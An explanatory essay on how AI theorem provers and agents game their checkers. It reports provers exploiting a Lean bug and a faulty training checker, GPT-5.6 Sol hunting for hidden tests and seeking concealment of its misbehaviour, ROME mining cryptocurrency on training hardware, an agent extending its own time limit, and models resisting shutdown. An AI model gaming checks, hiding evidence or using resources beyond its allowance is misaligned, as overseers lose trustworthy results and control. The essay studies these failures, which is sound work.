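The most striking result so far is the Riemann proof of November 2026, which a mathematician found with a general language model. Scores on standard tests have also risen quickly. In April 2025 DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Lean prover, solved 49 of the 658 problems (7.4%) in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems in Lean. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists another prover, Seed-Prover 1.5, as solving 87.9% eight months later, with an undisclosed amount of search. In June 2026 the best system in First Proof, a test of ten research questions, got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

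The behavior of these systems in training and testing is evidence about what they aim for, but most incidents have more than one possible explanation. If a system aims to get its answer accepted, it should look for another way to do so when the first stops working. If it is following a learned habit, it should stay close to whatever earned reward in training, even where that no longer helps. If it misread an instruction, clearer wording should change what it does.

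### A new skill that was partly a bug

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was trained with the usual pass-or-fail reward from Lean. It has versions with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters, and users can have either one reason in words before writing the proof or write the proof straight away.

The developers' report, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), describes an unexpected success by the small model. When it wrote proofs straight away, it solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large model had not, which raised their combined total from 49 to 62. The developers noticed that the small model's proofs often used particular lemmas about the sizes of sets, and they presented this as a skill it had discovered through reinforcement learning.

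*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) attributes at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to a bug in Lean, including two PutnamBench solutions from the small model. The software around Lean's kernel had reported success for theorems that never passed the kernel's ordinary check; the kernel itself had not approved a false proof. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. *Prover Agent* (2025) takes its scores for the model from a second version of DeepSeek's report, which corrects the problem.

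In the original scores, the small model solved 23 PutnamBench problems when it wrote proofs straight away but only 11 when it reasoned first, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. On the report's four other benchmarks, reasoning first gave the better score. The reversal on PutnamBench was a warning sign that probably deserved a closer look.

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) re-examined the small model using a version of Lean that still had the bug. They compared sampling whole proofs from the model with a tree search, in which the model proposes intermediate steps and Lean's verdicts help decide which to explore further. For every accepted proof, they had Lean list the axioms that the theorem depends on. Lean uses a stand-in axiom wherever part of a proof is missing, so a theorem that depends on that axiom has no complete proof.

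| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted at first | Left after the audit | Share removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

When the model sampled whole proofs, quadrupling the number of attempts produced one more genuine solution and four more false ones. A developer who looked only at accepted proofs would have greatly overestimated the benefit of the extra compute, though these are small numbers from a single run of the benchmark. Vamshi and Yang do not blame the tree search for the false proofs. At 128 attempts, the audit removed almost the same proportion of proofs from tree search as from whole-proof sampling, which supports their view. The search seems to have found more proofs of both kinds, genuine and false.

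The same audit found no false proofs from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, on any of four benchmarks. DeepSeek's model succeeded in exploiting the bug only on PutnamBench. On one set of 200 physics problems, the suspicious pattern appeared in its attempts at only one problem, and none of those attempts passed. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model did not know enough formal physics to set up the context that the exploit needs.

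This looks like a learned habit in a system that does only mathematics. The model repeated one kind of proof where it happened to work, and there is no sign that it looked for a different flaw where it didn't. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude more broadly that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are too few to support that, given the clean results for the two other provers. A prover can exploit a loophole only if its attempts hit on it by chance often enough for training to reinforce it.

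### Training against a faulty checker

Once a prover finds a loophole, training can spread the behaviour very quickly. Wang and colleagues trained LongCat-Flash-Prover, a 560-billion-parameter model, to translate problems into Lean and prove them using Lean tools. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, its pass rate on the training problems rose sharply. The developers investigated and found serious gaps in their checker. It confirmed that the proof compiled in Lean and that the target theorem was unchanged, but it did not check the rest of the file closely enough.

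The researchers wrote a stricter checker and resumed training with it from step 80. They then gave 1,024 training problems to the model from each run, using step 100 of the run with the faulty checker and step 96 of the run with the stricter one.

| Proofs that pass | Faulty checker in training | Repaired checker in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lean compiles the file | 1,003 | 715 |
| The theorem is also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
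| The stricter check also finds no cheating | 286 | 499 |

The first model's proofs passed the old checks on 97.6% of the problems, far more than the second model's, but 713 of its 999 accepted proofs failed the stricter check. It produced fewer genuine proofs than the second model, 286 against 499, so cheating had partly replaced proving. The second model also wrote 203 proofs that passed the old checks but failed the stricter one, and it may have learned some of the cheating before step 80.

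LongCat-Flash-Prover is harder to classify than DeepSeek's small prover because it keeps most of the general reasoning ability of the language model it came from, and it cheated in several ways instead of one. Either a success objective or a collection of habits would explain this. A developer could try to tell them apart by giving the cheating model a repaired checker, without retraining it, and seeing whether it looked for a new gap. The developers sensibly went back to step 80, but that did not test this.

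The Lean community has since released comparator, a program that checks proofs against a short list of approved axioms and rejects some risky commands. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call it an important step but say it leaves some problems unsolved, including the kind of bug behind the DeepSeek proofs. They recommend that developers also use the strictest available checks to determine the reward in training. The LongCat results support this recommendation, because a strict audit of the finished model would have exposed the false proofs but would not have recovered the genuine ones that the model no longer found.

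A model can also game a checker without accessing or changing anything off limits. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) examines inductive reasoning, in which a language model has to state the general rule behind labelled examples. Suppose the examples say that 2, 4 and 8 belong to a set and that 3 and 5 do not. A model could answer "the set contains 2, 4 and 8" instead of "the set contains the even numbers". A checker that tests only the examples would accept both. The paper finds that models exploit gaps like this in their checkers. These are general language models, and a learned habit is enough to explain their answers, because a list received the same reward as a rule.

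Earlier research on faulty rewards found that more capable systems sometimes exploited them more, but *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports the opposite for one kind of bluff. Models receive a reward for answering that a statement is derivable, whether or not this is true, and need not supply a certificate (evidence that a program can check). In experiments covering three tasks and models from two families, models that were better at producing certificates bluffed less.

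That fits the earlier example of a prover that can spend its last hour either looking for a proof or attacking the checker. The better it is at finding proofs, the less it gains from the attack. But habit would produce the same pattern, because a model that often earns its reward honestly has its honest attempts reinforced. The result therefore does not show that the models weighed one plan against another.

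### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

A prover can also succeed too easily because the problem is misstated. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic tests on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, a program certified a flaw, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem or a contradiction in its assumptions. These totals count the same flaw again in each version of a benchmark, and more than half of the certified cases come from ProverBench, which DeepSeek introduced with its prover, so the totals don't give an error rate for Lean problems in general.

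Many of the warnings concern Lean's conventions for arithmetic. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. So a − b + b = a is false when a is 2 and b is 3, since the left side equals 3. Someone who writes natural numbers but means integers has asked a different question from the one they intended.

Such mistakes can make a theorem much easier to prove. Aristotle, a prover from the AI company Harmonic, proved a formal version of number 124 in a well-known collection of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Aristotle is a pure mathematics system, and it did prove the statement it received. The failure is a case of misread instructions, except that the misreading happened when the problem was translated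 into Lean. The expression objective would have led to the same proof, because the string Aristotle returned is a valid proof of the formal statement.

A prover that exposes a badly stated problem helps its users, as long as somebody reads the result. In the same work on Erdős problems, Aristotle helped to reveal missing assumptions and a condition on the wrong variable. Badly stated problems are more dangerous when people count solved problems without looking at them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that provers scored lower on the ProofNet benchmark after people repaired statements that were too weak.

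Other flaws make a problem impossible to solve, which allows a small test of whether provers cheat when they can't succeed honestly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave DeepSeek's small prover and a Kimina prover 20 faulty statements that had no proof. Neither prover solved any. When given corrected versions, DeepSeek's prover solved three and the Kimina prover solved two.

DeepSeek's prover had exploited a bug elsewhere, but its score of zero out of 20 here is some evidence, though not strong, against a general drive to attack the checker when no valid proof exists. Twenty problems is a small sample, and a count of accepted proofs does not show whether either model tried to cheat and failed.

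### Gaps in proofs that people have to read

No proof-checking kernel can verify proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, so an answer is accepted when it convinces a reader. First Proof is the most careful trial so far of how models do on such proofs. According to Nature, ten researchers each contributed a question they had answered in their own work but not yet published, which reduces the chance that a model can repeat a proof from its training data.

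In the trial round in February 2026, the First Proof team tested several language models on its problems. The models produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American. A nearly identical proof already existed for one of those two. A sketch of the proof for another problem was also online, but the models failed to fill in its gaps.

The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that "The models are not very honest" (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). Mohammed Abouzaid, a member of the First Proof team, said the round had shown how hard the answers can be to check. The models make mistakes that one would not expect from a person who understood the words, so a reader who takes fluent use of technical terms as a sign of competence will trust these proofs too much.

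Litt's remark describes the proofs well but does not establish what produced them. A model that has noticed a gap and hidden it can write the same text as one that never noticed. Feng and colleagues found earlier that a model, when checking separately, could spot flaws it had missed while writing, which suggests that models often do not notice the gaps as they write. A habit of always finishing the proof, like the guessing that some rewards encourage, would be enough to produce such proofs. These were general language models, and the trial contains no clear sign that they were trying to deceive anyone in particular.

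Companies' own entries are weaker evidence about what the models do without human help. OpenAI says that people sometimes suggested its model retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented. For some problems, people picked the best of several attempts. Picking among attempts is a reasonable way to get good mathematics, but it selects for proofs that look right to the person choosing.

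For the second round, the team planned to hire mathematicians as anonymous reviewers. The reported result was still that the solutions to "six or seven" problems were basically right. Checking the proofs with Lean's kernel would have produced a single number, but the kernel can only check proofs written in Lean.

### A measurement that depends on how one counts cheating

The difference between valid and accepted answers has become large enough to spoil a measurement of a model's ability. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

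METR normally counts cheating as failure, which put the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), but this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

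The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy the task did not allow. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent program. In some attempts, the model looked for hidden tests or the expected answer instead of doing the task.

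METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks also affect how often models cheat. Misread instructions may therefore account for part of the rate, but they explain the rest poorly. METR saw the model reason about the test environment, and OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. It would have no need to hide what it did if it had only misunderstood a rule. Of the evidence so far, this comes closest to showing a success objective that counts any accepted answer, valid or not.

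GPT-5.6 Sol is a general agent, and these were software tasks. The result is a reason to be cautious about using such a model to prove theorems, but it doesn't show how provers in general behave.

METR took some reassurance from how visible the behaviour was. If OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating and concealment, METR argues, it would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR adds that it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Both points are sensible, but together they make the evidence hard to use, since neither more nor less visible cheating would show that a model was safe. (OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

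### Compute and time that nobody had granted

There is much less evidence that AI systems take compute than that they exploit checkers, and the best-known case does not fit the theory well. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the development of ROME, a general agent that learned to write code and use tools. A firewall at Alibaba Cloud reported a burst of security violations from ROME's training servers. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an intruder, but the violations kept recurring, and their times matched episodes in the training records in which the agent was running code.

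The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. It had also diverted some of the team's training processors to mining cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its tasks or necessary to complete them.

*Let It Flow* calls these events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning with tools. The phrase combines two incompatible explanations, because a side effect does nothing for the objective. Mining used compute meant for the agent's own training, so it did not give the agent more resources. It could have served a longer plan, such as earning money to rent other machines, but the account describes no such plan.

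ROME's mining is therefore poor evidence for a success objective. It was more likely a learned habit, perhaps one that began with something in the training data and survived because nothing penalised it. Testing this would require checking whether episodes with mining earned more reward than similar episodes without it. The incident does show that a general agent in training can misuse hardware on a real network, and that its developers may first learn of the misuse through firewall alerts.

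An older case looks more like the incentive to gain time. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported on the AI Scientist, a general agent that ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers about them. When experiments took too long, the agent sometimes tried to extend its time limit instead of making its code faster. More time would have helped it finish, which is why a system with the success objective would be expected to seek it. But programmers often raise time limits on slow scripts, and language models are trained on a great deal of their code. The agent may have been copying a common fix, or may have treated the limit as a setting it was free to change.

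Formal provers have shown nothing as dramatic. The closest example in DeepSeek's report is that the large model, when prompted to write a proof straight away, often added short comments in ordinary language that resembled steps of reasoning. Its answers on one benchmark averaged 762 tokens, compared with 443 for the small model. Nobody had asked for the comments, and they used extra compute. This seems to be a harmless learned habit that may help the model find proofs in a mode meant to work without reasoning.

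There is no well-known case of a formal prover trying to take over hardware. That would be expected if provers had only search habits, but also if they had a success objective and could do nothing except write Lean. A more informative test would give a prover a legitimate way to request more compute and record whether it did so more often when the extra compute would help.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper by Yufei He and colleagues, tests language models directly for instrumental goals, comparing models trained mainly by reinforcement learning with models trained on human feedback. In its first experiments, a model given the task of making money sometimes tried to copy itself. The task was not mathematical, and these were general models responding to scenarios that researchers had written. A model can respond this way because it has an objective to succeed or because stories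 about AI often go that way, so the test is weak evidence about what a prover would do.

In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, some general language models interfered with an attempt to shut them down while they were working through simple math problems. Clearer instructions to allow the shutdown often made this rarer, which suggests that a misread instruction was part of the cause. In July 2026, general agents from OpenAI taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently in large part to learn how the test was scored. This fits an objective of succeeding better than it fits a habit or a misunderstanding.
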